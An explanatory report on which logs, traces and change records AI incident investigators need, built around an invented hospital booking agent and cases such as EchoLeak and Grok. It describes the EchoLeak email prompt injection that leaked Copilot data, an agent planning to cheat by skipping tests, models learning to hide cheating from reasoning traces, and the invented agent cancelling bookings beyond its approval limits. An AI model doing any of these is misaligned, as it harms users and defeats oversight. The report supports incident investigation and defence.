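# Evidence for AI incident investigations: which technical and organisational records are needed, and how to preserve them after deployment

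## What an investigation has to reconstruct

An AI incident investigation examines how an AI system already in use caused harm or nearly did. The method comes from aviation, healthcare and heavy industry, where investigators gather records, reconstruct the sequence of events and look for correctable causes. AI investigations need different records, which many organisations that run AI systems do not yet keep.

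### Incidents and near misses

Much of the later work on AI incidents builds on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, a set of circumstances or a chain of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. The definition covers four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Health includes psychological harm, and property includes financial loss. "Use" includes misuse and use outside the intended purpose, so an incident can occur even when a system works as its designers intended.

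A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD paper classes near misses separately, as "AI hazards", while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares current definitions and finds no agreement on the boundary between near misses and incidents. Legal definitions, which trigger reporting duties, differ again. The boundary matters less to an investigator than to a regulator, because the same chain of causes can lead to injury in one case and a near miss in another, and an investigator needs the same records to explain either. Mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

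### A hospital example

We will use one invented case as an example throughout. A hospital uses an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a database connection, to manage outpatient bookings. The agent is allowed to propose cancelling bookings that look like duplicates, but a clerk must approve each cancellation before it takes effect. At 09:14 on Tuesday 3 March, the agent cancels 212 appointments, none of which are duplicates.

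The event is an incident under the OECD definition if delayed treatment makes even one patient worse, but it may be only a near miss if staff restore every booking before anyone loses a slot. In either case, the booking database records only that 212 entries changed status at 09:14. It does not show whether a clerk approved the change, whether the agent still needed approval that morning, or why the bookings looked like duplicates.

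### Intended operation and actual behaviour

To explain the cancellations, investigators compare what the agent did with its intended operation, meaning what its specification, permissions and operators' expectations provided for, as documented before the incident. The documents need to predate the incident because, once 212 patients have lost their appointments, the people involved are likely to remember having wanted a cautious agent. A procedure from January, with a version number and an author, is better evidence of what the hospital asked for than their recollections.

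Both halves of the comparison need records, and a gap in either can leave the question permanently unanswered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the comparison as a check of recorded actions against a stated rule, with three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the rule requires prior approval for every cancellation but the log entries have no field for approvals, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log contains.

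In one example, a company's agent queries customer records and then sends an email disclosing something it should not have. The log contains the query and the email, but not the agent's first attempt to send a different email, the policy check that blocked it, the agent's rewrite or the human approval of the second version. An auditor with only this log cannot tell whether the agent tried to get around the policy.

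The agent's own account does not fill such a gap. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a paper on the forensic use of agent logs, distinguishes between tool logs, which can establish the instruction submitted and the result returned, and accompanying explanations, which can establish only what the agent said. If the booking agent writes "cancelled with clerk approval", that shows only that the agent wrote it, so investigators need other evidence of the approval.

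The comparison can also show that the system behaved as intended. If the hospital's written rule defined a duplicate as any two bookings for one patient in one week, an agent that cancelled follow-up visits did what the rule required. The fault then lies with the rule and whoever approved it.

### Technical and organisational context

Contextual evidence consists of records of the circumstances in which a system was operating when an incident occurred. Sidhu and colleagues divide it into technical and organisational context. Technical context covers how users interacted with the system, what actions agents took, and changes to the system's task or permissions. These records help investigators see how behaviour diverged from intended operation. Organisational context covers design changes after deployment, documented safeguards, registers of the assumptions that safety depends on, oversight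 structures, and the channels through which people approve actions or escalate warnings. Investigators can use these records to judge whether a management decision or a gap in procedure contributed to the incident.

At the hospital, the technical context would include the data the agent read at 09:14 and the permissions it then held. The organisational context would include who granted those permissions, what that person believed about the clerk's check, and whether a booking supervisor had complained about false duplicates in February. An engineer could reconstruct all of the technical context and still not know why the hospital had given an agent with that weakness access to live bookings.

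### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most developed scheme for classifying the causes of agent incidents. It draws on research into human error in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the result of a chain of causes, and divides those causes into three groups.

**System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) and the scaffolding. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and returns its output. A tool call is a structured request from the model to use a tool, for example to change the status of a booking. Even the developer can find it hard to identify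 which system factors caused a problem. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI tentatively attributed this to the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

**Contextual factors** are specific to one occasion: how clearly someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and whether they worked, and what information it received. For example, a customer-service agent that usually looks up a shopper's order history may give generic advice whenever the order system limits its requests, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

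**Cognitive errors** are failures in handling the task itself. The agent may overlook an input (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose a bad course of action (decision-making) or carry out a good one badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors.

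The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. A badly chosen training reward, for example, is a system factor, but it also encodes the goal of a task. The paper recommends classifying each cause in the category that best helps identify a remedy.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that became public in 2025, shows why investigators cannot distinguish the three groups by the output alone. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot would read the email while working and disclose confidential data, without the user doing anything. Security researchers demonstrated the attack and Microsoft fixed the flaw, so on the published facts it was closer to a near miss than to an incident.

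Private data went to an outsider, and this visible output would have been the same whatever had gone wrong inside the system. Copilot's scaffolding blocked neither the hidden instructions nor the outgoing data, but its design is not public, so outside investigators cannot tell how its defences fell short. Copilot's access to an inbox that strangers can write to was a contextual factor. The model either failed to distinguish the planted command from a genuine request, or distinguished it and complied anyway. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different repairs. To weigh them, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and the change logs for Copilot's defences before and after the fix. The public advisories contain none of these records.

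*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states more generally that the root cause of such an incident may be a combination of natural-language input, model behaviour, the state of the retrieved data and the execution of tools. The survey contrasts this with traditional software, which slightly overstates the difference, since ordinary outages often have several causes too. However, natural-language text, such as a sentence in an email, was seldom one of those causes.

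For the hospital, the scheme yields hypotheses that investigators can test. A new version of the scaffolding might have skipped the approval step. An overnight data import might have given unrelated bookings the same reference number. The model might have misread a column. The scheme has no obvious place for the clerk, who had forty seconds to review 212 proposals, because its three groups mostly concern the agent and its inputs. The aviation classification that the paper cites as a model, by contrast, has whole levels for supervision and organisational influences. The organisational context described by Sidhu and colleagues covers these factors, so an investigation needs both schemes.

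### Who holds the records

One organisation rarely holds all the evidence. The provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it to the deployer, which uses it in its own work or service. In the example, a software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Another company may have supplied a component of the system, such as the general-purpose model inside it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, distinguishes this component provider from the provider of the system.

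Providers usually hold the training records, the model's version history, the scaffolding code and the change logs. Deployers usually hold the permissions they granted, their operating procedures, the approvals their staff gave and the data the agent worked on. Users may hold evidence that neither company can see. Ezell and colleagues mention browser settings, the accounts a user let an agent access, and the software installed on the user's machine.

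The activity log is the time-stamped record of everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding. Who holds it depends on where the scaffolding runs and who supplies the tools. A hospital that runs the scaffolding on its own servers will have most of the log, but one that buys a hosted service may have to ask the provider for it. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, used a browser that OpenAI supplied, so the company could obtain details of a session that would otherwise have stayed on the user's computer.

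Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of downstream applications. The same holds for causes. For example, the software company might be able to prove which model version proposed the cancellations but not know that the hospital had told its clerks to approve proposals in bulk. How much of the other side's material an investigator may examine is a separate and often contentious problem.

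### Why public databases seldom settle causes

Thousands of AI incidents are on public record, but investigators can't readily learn their causes from these records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Both collections consist mainly of news reports. Volunteers submit most of the material for the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it.

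The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic process. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A model then writes the summary and assigns the type and severity of harm from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only a subset of events. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event. This makes causes harder to study, because analysis tends to come out months after the first headlines.

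Many events never get that far. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers tends to get through, unlike slow or diffuse harm. The hospital's cancellations could easily go unrecognised as an AI failure if the local newspaper put them down to a "computer error".

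Even when an incident is recorded in a database, the entry lacks the evidence needed to tell one cause from another. Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases contain no activity logs, system details or tool information. In their example, the AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which doesn't establish whether, say, the instructions given to human raters had skewed the training. They also cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A classification without those details would treat both as the same kind of accident.

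Larger samples have the same limitation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on 9,705 news articles from three databases, but its corpus still contains only what organisations chose to communicate or what courts, regulators and journalists brought to light. Such collections do give a minimum count of recorded harm, and a hospital can learn from them about a type of failure it had not considered. For causes, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) suggests that policymakers may need to seek information from "specific actors with privileged access". In the hospital case, those actors are the hospital and its supplier.

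### Questions and the records that could answer them

Investigators at the hospital would need to ask at least the following, and several of the answers depend on more than one organisation.

| Question | Record that could answer it | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent supposed to do? | Specification, system prompt and operating procedure, in the versions that applied on 3 March | Provider and hospital |
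| What did it do at 09:14, and in what order? | Activity log | Whoever runs the scaffolding |
| What information did it have in front of it? | Inputs in the activity log; a snapshot, meaning a copy of the booking data as it stood at that moment | Provider and hospital |
| Why did genuine bookings look like duplicates? | Reasoning trace, meaning the text the model wrote while working out what to do, checked against the inputs | Usually the provider |
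| Had anything in the system changed recently? | Version history, configuration records and change logs | Provider; hospital for its own settings |
| Could the agent cancel without approval, and since when? | Permission record, meaning the history of what the agent was allowed to do and who allowed it | Hospital |
| Did a clerk approve, and on the basis of what information? | Approval entries and a record of what the screen displayed | Hospital |
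| How did staff use the agent on an ordinary day? | Interaction records, staff guidance and training material | Hospital |
| Why did managers think a mass cancellation could not happen? | Risk-assumption register, meaning a maintained list of the beliefs on which safety depends | Hospital and provider |
| Had anyone warned of this? | Escalation record, meaning who raised a warning, who received it and what they decided; earlier near-miss reports | Either organisation |
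| Whom did the cancellations harm, and how badly? | Booking history, patient complaints and clinical records | Hospital |

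## Records of what the system saw and did

At each step, an agent's model replies to its input with text or a tool call, and the scaffolding adds the tool's result to the next input. A complete activity log covers every component, including the filters and the code that assembles the input, so that investigators can find where something first went wrong.

A shortened log for the hospital's agent might look like this. The "Parent" column gives the entry that started each one.

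| Entry | Parent | Time | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:13:02 | Task | Request from the booking desk: "Clear the duplicate bookings for next week" |
| 2 | 1 | 09:13:03 | Model call | Input: system prompt and request. Output: request to run `list_bookings` |
| 3 | 1 | 09:13:05 | Tool call | `list_bookings`, 9 to 13 March. Result: 1,904 rows, including booking 58213 (eye clinic, patient 40117, 10 March) and booking 60954 (fracture clinic, patient 40117, 12 March) |
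| 4 | 1 | 09:13:20 | Model call | Input: system prompt, request and all 1,904 rows. Reasoning: "212 patients appear twice. These are duplicates, so the later booking in each pair can go." Output: request to run `cancel_bookings` on 212 booking numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:00 | Permission check | `cancel_bookings`: allowed |
| 6 | 1 | 09:14:01 | Tool call | `cancel_bookings` with 212 booking numbers, including 60954. Result: 212 cancelled, no errors |
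| 7 | 1 | 09:14:03 | Model call | Output: "I have cancelled 212 duplicate bookings." |

The eye clinic and the fracture clinic number their patients separately, so patient number 40117 refers to a different person at each clinic. The log does not show this, so investigators would have to learn it from the clinics' registers.

### One step, record by record

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the groups of causes it can help identify: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They based these matches on reasoned judgement. They applied their framework in detail to only one case, EchoLeak, and had no logs for it.

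The system prompt can show whether system factors contributed to an incident. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Investigators could have explained this from the text of the prompt, but not from the users' messages. In the hospital case, an instruction in the prompt to cancel duplicates would confirm a system factor, whereas an instruction only to propose cancellations would rule out that explanation.

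The user's request is part of the context because it defines the task. Ezell and colleagues note that "a concise summary" leaves more to interpretation than "a three-sentence summary". The booking desk's word "clear" is similarly ambiguous because it could mean proposing cancellations or making them. The request also shows that nobody at the desk asked the agent to empty a clinic, which rules out one form of misuse.

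Retrieved material can show that the agent received false, incomplete or malicious information. Entry 3 shows that it received the same patient number for bookings at two clinics. To rule out a hidden instruction, investigators would need the full text of every row, including any notes field that patients or other outsiders can write in.

The scaffolding combines these pieces into the context window, the full input the model receives when it replies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the assembled context window among the evidence that exists only briefly and is rarely stored. Without it, investigators must guess how the software joined the pieces. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages. If the hospital's scaffolding had dropped the clinic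 column, the model would have had no sign that the bookings belonged to different clinics, and the cause would be a system factor. Entry 4 contains the complete rows, which rules out that fault and makes it more likely that the model overlooked or misinterpreted the clinic names.

A reasoning trace can help with all three groups of causes, because it may contain a false assumption or a stated plan. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote about cheating by skipping unit tests, which are automatic checks on code. In entry 4, the false assumption is that a repeated patient number means a repeated patient.

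The log should hold both the tool call that the model requested and the call that the scaffolding sent. If the model had listed 12 bookings and the scaffolding had sent 212, the code would be at fault. If the model had settled on 12 in its reasoning but written 212 in its request, that would be an action execution error. Entries 4 and 6 match, so neither error occurred.

The tool's result can confirm a contextual cause, such as an outage or a refused login. Here it contains no errors, so the cancellation tool probably did not fail.

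Filter decisions come from any component that can block or alter what passes through, such as a permission check or a scanner for malicious instructions. They provide evidence about system factors. A log needs an entry for every request a filter allows as well as every one it blocks, because otherwise investigators cannot tell whether the filter approved a request or never ran. Entry 5 shows that the permission check ran but does not record the reason for its decision. A clerk may have spent the preceding forty seconds reviewing the list, or the agent may have had standing permission and been waiting. Investigators would need the approval and permission records to determine which happened.

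The final output shows what the agent told staff. If it conflicts with the tool's result, investigators can confirm that the agent's report was misleading, but they can seldom determine the cause from the output alone.

Investigators need pairs of records to rule out most causes. For example, they can detect a misunderstood request only by reading it alongside the response. Ezell and colleagues, however, assess each record separately, and their table links user requests only to contextual factors.

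### Evidence from tools

The activity log covers the agent's side of a tool call, but investigators also need to know what the tool was, how the agent gained access to it and what it changed. Ezell and colleagues link all this evidence to contextual factors.

A version number shows whether the tool had changed. If an update on Monday night had removed the clinic code that `list_bookings` put in front of each patient number, the new version would explain why the numbers began to collide on Tuesday. Ezell and colleagues also want the tool's instructions from the time, including archived copies of any that were public web pages.

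Error records should include the cause of the failure as well as the error code, because an agent may work around a failure without mentioning it. For instance, if a web page is blocked, the final answer may be worse but show no other sign of the problem.

The tool's state means the data and settings it held before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the machine became unusable. An investigator could see what the agent did from the list of commands, but without a record of the earlier state, they could not be sure which commands had changed anything or how to undo the changes.

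For the hospital, the earlier state is the 212 bookings as they stood before 09:14. The later state includes anything the booking system did automatically, such as offering the freed slots to patients on a waiting list. The agent did not request those offers, so its log would not show them, but they could prevent staff from restoring every booking.

An agent may use its own account, the developer's credentials or a user's login, so investigators need a record of which one it used. If the booking agent used a clerk's login, the booking database would list the clerk as the person who cancelled the appointments.

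Activity logs don't capture some tool evidence. For example, a log made of browser screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

### How entries form a trace

A busy agent may handle many tasks at once, and several computers may log parts of the same task, so the software gives every entry for one task the same trace identifier. Each entry also has its own identifier and records its parent's. From these three identifiers, a program can rebuild the order of calls as a tree, even when the clocks on different machines disagree slightly.

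OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, calls each timed entry a "span". The project's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a typical tree of spans for an agent, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and, below it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. In the hospital's log, entry 1 would be the `invoke_agent` span, entries 2, 4 and 7 would be `chat` spans, and entries 3 and 6 would be `execute_tool` spans.

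A tool-call identifier links the model's request in entry 4 to the action in entry 6. A conversation identifier links separate tasks from one session, which helps investigators find any misleading instruction the booking desk gave the agent an hour earlier.

Parent-child links establish which component started which. They do not establish influence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguish links by their origin:

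- **Instrumented** links come directly from the running software. The hospital's log can establish in this way that the patient list went into the second model call.
- **Inferred** links are later judgements by a person or another model. That the repeated patient numbers led to the cancellations is an inference, and testing it means changing the numbers and running the agent again.
- **Declared** links come from the agent's own statements, such as a citation or a stated reason. The survey treats them as the weakest.

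The three kinds of link are easy to confuse in an investigation report, because diagrams show them all as arrows. The survey recommends labelling each link with its origin. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests a complete chain from source to outcome, so there is little evidence on how reliably anyone can reconstruct one. The survey selected works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and may have missed some.

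### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI name the fields in these spans so that tools from different companies can read each other's traces. The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August.

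OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in its last version before the move, tells developers of existing software not to switch to newer field names by default. Two parts of one agent may therefore use different names for the same thing, so investigators need to know which version of the conventions each part followed.

The default settings matter more. The conventions say software should record instructions, inputs and outputs only if its operator opts in, because such content is often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. With these defaults, the hospital would know that the model had run three times, how many tokens (fragments of words) each call had used, and that `list_bookings` and `cancel_bookings` had run without a recorded error. It would not have the patient list, the reasoning or the booking numbers in the cancellation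 call.

This default is defensible for a hospital, since the missing content is mostly patients' details. For live systems, the conventions recommend storing content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. However, the text before the move listed a common format for these references as still to be defined, so each organisation had to devise its own.

Opting in does not produce a complete record either:

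- Software may truncate the messages it records.
- For retrieved documents, the conventions ask for only an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits a document later, the identifier will lead to the wrong text.
- The `execute_tool` span has no field for the tool's version or for its state before and after the call.
- The list of standard operations includes no permission check, so the hospital would have to define entry 5 itself.

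An organisation can add its own fields for all of these, but it has to do so before an incident. Staff may not think to add them if they assume that a standard trace is a full activity log. Where to install the logging and which tasks to record are separate decisions.

### EchoLeak: the public record and the missing logs

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful test of how much investigators can learn without an activity log. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that EchoLeak exploited weaknesses typical of this design and exposed whatever data was in Copilot's context. The Aim Labs researchers behind the findings contacted Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the fix in May, and the findings became public on 11 June.

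The official record is the entry for CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of security flaws. The copy held by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection in Copilot that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. The field for the affected version contains only a dash. The entry marks Copilot as a hosted-only service, so customers probably had no version number to cite.

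The rest of the entry classifies the flaw but doesn't explain it or identify the part of Copilot that failed. Microsoft gave it a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. They disagreed on whether the effects reached beyond the vulnerable component and whether an attacker could also alter data. An older copy of the entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the weakness as "command injection", while the current record uses the broader category "injection".

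Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns a different Copilot flaw from EchoLeak, also describes the flaw in one sentence. These entries help administrators decide how urgently to act, but they are not designed to explain causes.

The public record establishes that the flaw was real and that an attack needed no action by the user. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Outsiders have little means of checking that statement. A victim might not have noticed an attack that required no action, so the best evidence would be in Microsoft's own logs.

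Several missing records could narrow down the cause:

- **The filter's decisions on the email.** Outside researchers can show that a message got past Copilot's defences. The filter's log would show whether it had examined the message and passed it, which calls for a better filter, or had never received it, which calls for a change in the scaffolding.
- **The retrieval log and the assembled input.** These would show why an outsider's email entered the same input as confidential material, and whether the scaffolding had marked it as untrusted. If it had, the model's handling of the input would become the more likely cause.
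- **The reasoning trace.** This might indicate whether the model had recognised the hidden command as foreign.
- **The checks on outgoing data.** Their log would show whether Copilot had tested the response before releasing it, and against which rule.

Outsiders could not easily fill these gaps by experiment, because Microsoft had fixed the service before the findings came out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out more generally that investigators who can access only a system's inputs and outputs can no longer reproduce its original behaviour once the provider updates it.

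### Truncated inputs

An incomplete log can be more misleading than a missing one. OpenTelemetry's conventions let software shorten individual messages while keeping the surrounding data structure intact, so a shortened entry can still look complete to the program that reads it.

If the hospital's log kept only the first 200 of the 1,904 rows, booking 60954 might be absent. An investigator could then conclude that the model had cancelled a booking it had never seen. The log could have the same gap if the scaffolding had cut the list before sending it to the model, in which case the model really would have worked from incomplete data.

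The log needs to record the input's original length and which component cut it, so that investigators can tell whether the text was cut before it reached the model or only in the log. The token count is a rough check. If the model processed 60,000 tokens and the stored input contains only 6,000, the cut probably happened in the log.

### Agent memory

Some agents save notes during one task and read them during another, sometimes weeks later. Suppose the hospital's agent correctly removed a double booking in January and saved the note "same patient number twice means duplicate". On 3 March the scaffolding could have added that note to the model's input. The log for that morning would contain the note but not its origin, so an investigator could not tell from the log whether the agent wrote it after one good decision, a developer added it, or an outsider planted it through a booking comment.

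Each origin requires a different repair, so a memory record needs to include the author, the time, the source material and every earlier version. Wang and colleagues point out that when a memory store does not keep versions, investigators can only infer that one note replaced another. They add that a model may act on a note without mentioning it, so a note that does not appear in the reasoning trace may still have influenced the model.

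Some monitoring products now keep this history. Latitude, for example, builds a versioned ledger from OpenTelemetry's memory spans and stores the full text of each write. The ledger includes only memory operations for which the agent produces a span, so it would omit a note that enters the memory store another way, such as through a manual edit.

### Messages through shared storage

When one agent calls another, the software can pass the trace identifier with the call. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover this for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Agents can also communicate without a call, when one writes to a file or database and another reads it later, but a file has no trace identifier unless someone adds one.

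For example, a separate agent that imports bookings overnight might write "possible duplicate" in the notes field of 212 bookings, and the booking agent would read those notes in the morning. Their logs would show an ordinary database write and an ordinary read. The two traces would share no identifier, and different companies might hold them. An investigator who looked only at the booking agent would find a plausible reason for its mistake and might never look for the import agent's message.

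Investigators can match the write to the read by content, location and time, as long as nobody has overwritten the field. The match is much more reliable if both logs record the version of the stored item and the storage system records who wrote it. Even then, the logs establish only that one agent wrote the message and the other received it. As Wang and colleagues note, no log can show that the outcome would have differed without the message. Their survey also found far fewer works on tracing between agents than on tools or memory.

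### What a reasoning trace can establish

Wang and colleagues classify a reasoning trace as model output, like the answer. The trace may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. For example, the model may cite a passage it did not use or leave out the one that decided the outcome.

Training can make a reasoning trace a less reliable record of the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task. Strong penalties could teach models to hide the behaviour from the trace. By late 2026, frontier models were also solving more hard problems without writing out their steps, and they had become better at controlling what the written steps contained. A short or unremarkable trace is therefore weaker evidence of harmless reasoning than it was a few years earlier.

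An explicit statement in a reasoning trace is stronger evidence than an omission. If a model writes that it will skip the tests and then skips them, the plan and the action corroborate each other. If it skips them without comment, investigators cannot conclude that it did so by accident. Reasoning traces also suggest hypotheses, because they often point to a specific input that investigators can check.

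In the hospital's case, the trace contains a rule to cancel the later booking where a patient appears twice. Investigators can apply that rule to the list in entry 3 and compare the result with the 212 booking numbers in entry 6. If the two sets are identical, the rule describes which bookings the agent selected, whatever computation produced the choice. Something else, such as a note in memory, may still have led the agent to treat those bookings as duplicates. To test that, investigators would have to correct the patient numbers and run the agent again with the same model and settings as on 3 March.

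## Records of versions, settings and permissions

To run the booking agent again as it was on 3 March, investigators need the model, instructions and settings it was using that morning. They also have to explain entry 5 of the activity log, which shows that the software allowed the agent to cancel 212 bookings but not why. For both tasks they need records of earlier changes, some of which may have been made months before the incident.

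### What needs a version

An AI system's behaviour can change even if its model name stays the same. Any part that can change independently therefore needs its own version number or dated copy.

| Component | What to record | A change that could have contributed to the cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, including any extra training for a particular use | A new version asks for confirmation less often |
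| System prompt | Full text, as the model received it | Someone replaces "propose cancelling" with "cancel" |
| Scaffolding | Code version and configuration | An update skips the approval step |
| Tools | Version, instructions and access rights | `cancel_bookings` starts to accept lists as well as single bookings |
| Filters | Rules and thresholds | Someone removes a limit on cancellations per hour |
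| Retrieval data | Version or dated copy of the data the agent can search | A migration puts two clinics' bookings in one list |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and random seed | A higher temperature makes unusual responses more likely |

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact versions of the model and the system, along with the temperature and random seed. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is, and the seed is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep a change log for each new model version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update and any changes to the scaffolding.

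Investigators may learn little from the model's name alone. In a case from spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the surrounding software. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API, its interface for other programs, were unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before answering, from high to medium. It reversed the change on 7 April.
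- On 26 March, it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. It removed the line on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

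A customer who kept using Claude Opus 4.6 on the default settings and often resumed old sessions would have worked under five conditions in under seven weeks, all with the same model name: lower effort, lower effort with the bug, the bug alone, neither, and then the new instruction.

### What a change entry should contain

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations record and time-stamp every model update, fine-tuning run, change to safety layers or tool access, and deployment approval when it occurs. Each entry needs at least six fields, shown here for a change the hospital made a week before the incident.

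| Field | The hospital's entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Added to the booking agent's account: the right to cancel without approval | Shows the exact difference; for edited text, this means the old and new wording |
| When it took effect | 24 February, 08:00 UTC | Places the change before or after each event in the activity log |
| Who made it | Systems administrator, identified by login | Identifies someone who can explain it |
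| Who approved it | Outpatient manager | Distinguishes an authorised change from an unauthorised one |
| Why | Data migration: the agent must cancel old copies of bookings after transferring them | Sets the limits of the change |
| When it expires | 27 February, 18:00 UTC | Shows whether the change should still have applied |

If nobody approved a change, the entry should record that, because an empty field could also mean that someone forgot to fill it in. The entry should give the time the change reached the running system, which may be hours after someone edited a file. For a gradual release, it should give the start and finish times and, if possible, the share of requests affected at each stage.

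### Grok and changes outside the approval process

A change to its prompt led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that an unauthorised change was made at approximately 3:15 AM PST on 14 May 2025 and directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI could establish these details even though, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever edited the prompt had circumvented the company's existing review.

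In its statement, xAI disclosed roughly what had changed and when, and that the change lacked approval, but it did not name the editor or give a motive. The time is also ambiguous, because California uses daylight time in May and 3:15 "PST", read literally, is 4:15 on local clocks. Recording times in UTC avoids this ambiguity, which matters because an hour can determine whether a change came before or after the first bad output.

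The company had faced a similar problem in February, which users caught because they could read Grok's prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that they had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said the company had reverted it once people pointed it out.

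After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the published history was incomplete. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts. xAI traced them to a change in upstream code, made at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, that had restored a set of deprecated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the change was live for 16 hours. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that some of the text xAI blamed did not appear in the published prompt history, which the company updated by hand.

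The text may still have been in xAI's internal records. But any prompt history maintained by hand contains only what someone remembered to publish, so the deployment software should create an entry automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Investigators should also compare the recorded prompt with the assembled input in the activity log, because code elsewhere in the system may add instructions that are not in the prompt file.

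### GPT-4o and several changes in one release

A complete change entry can identify the changes that might have caused an incident without showing which of them did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments to a model separately and then combines them into one update. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score that steers training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

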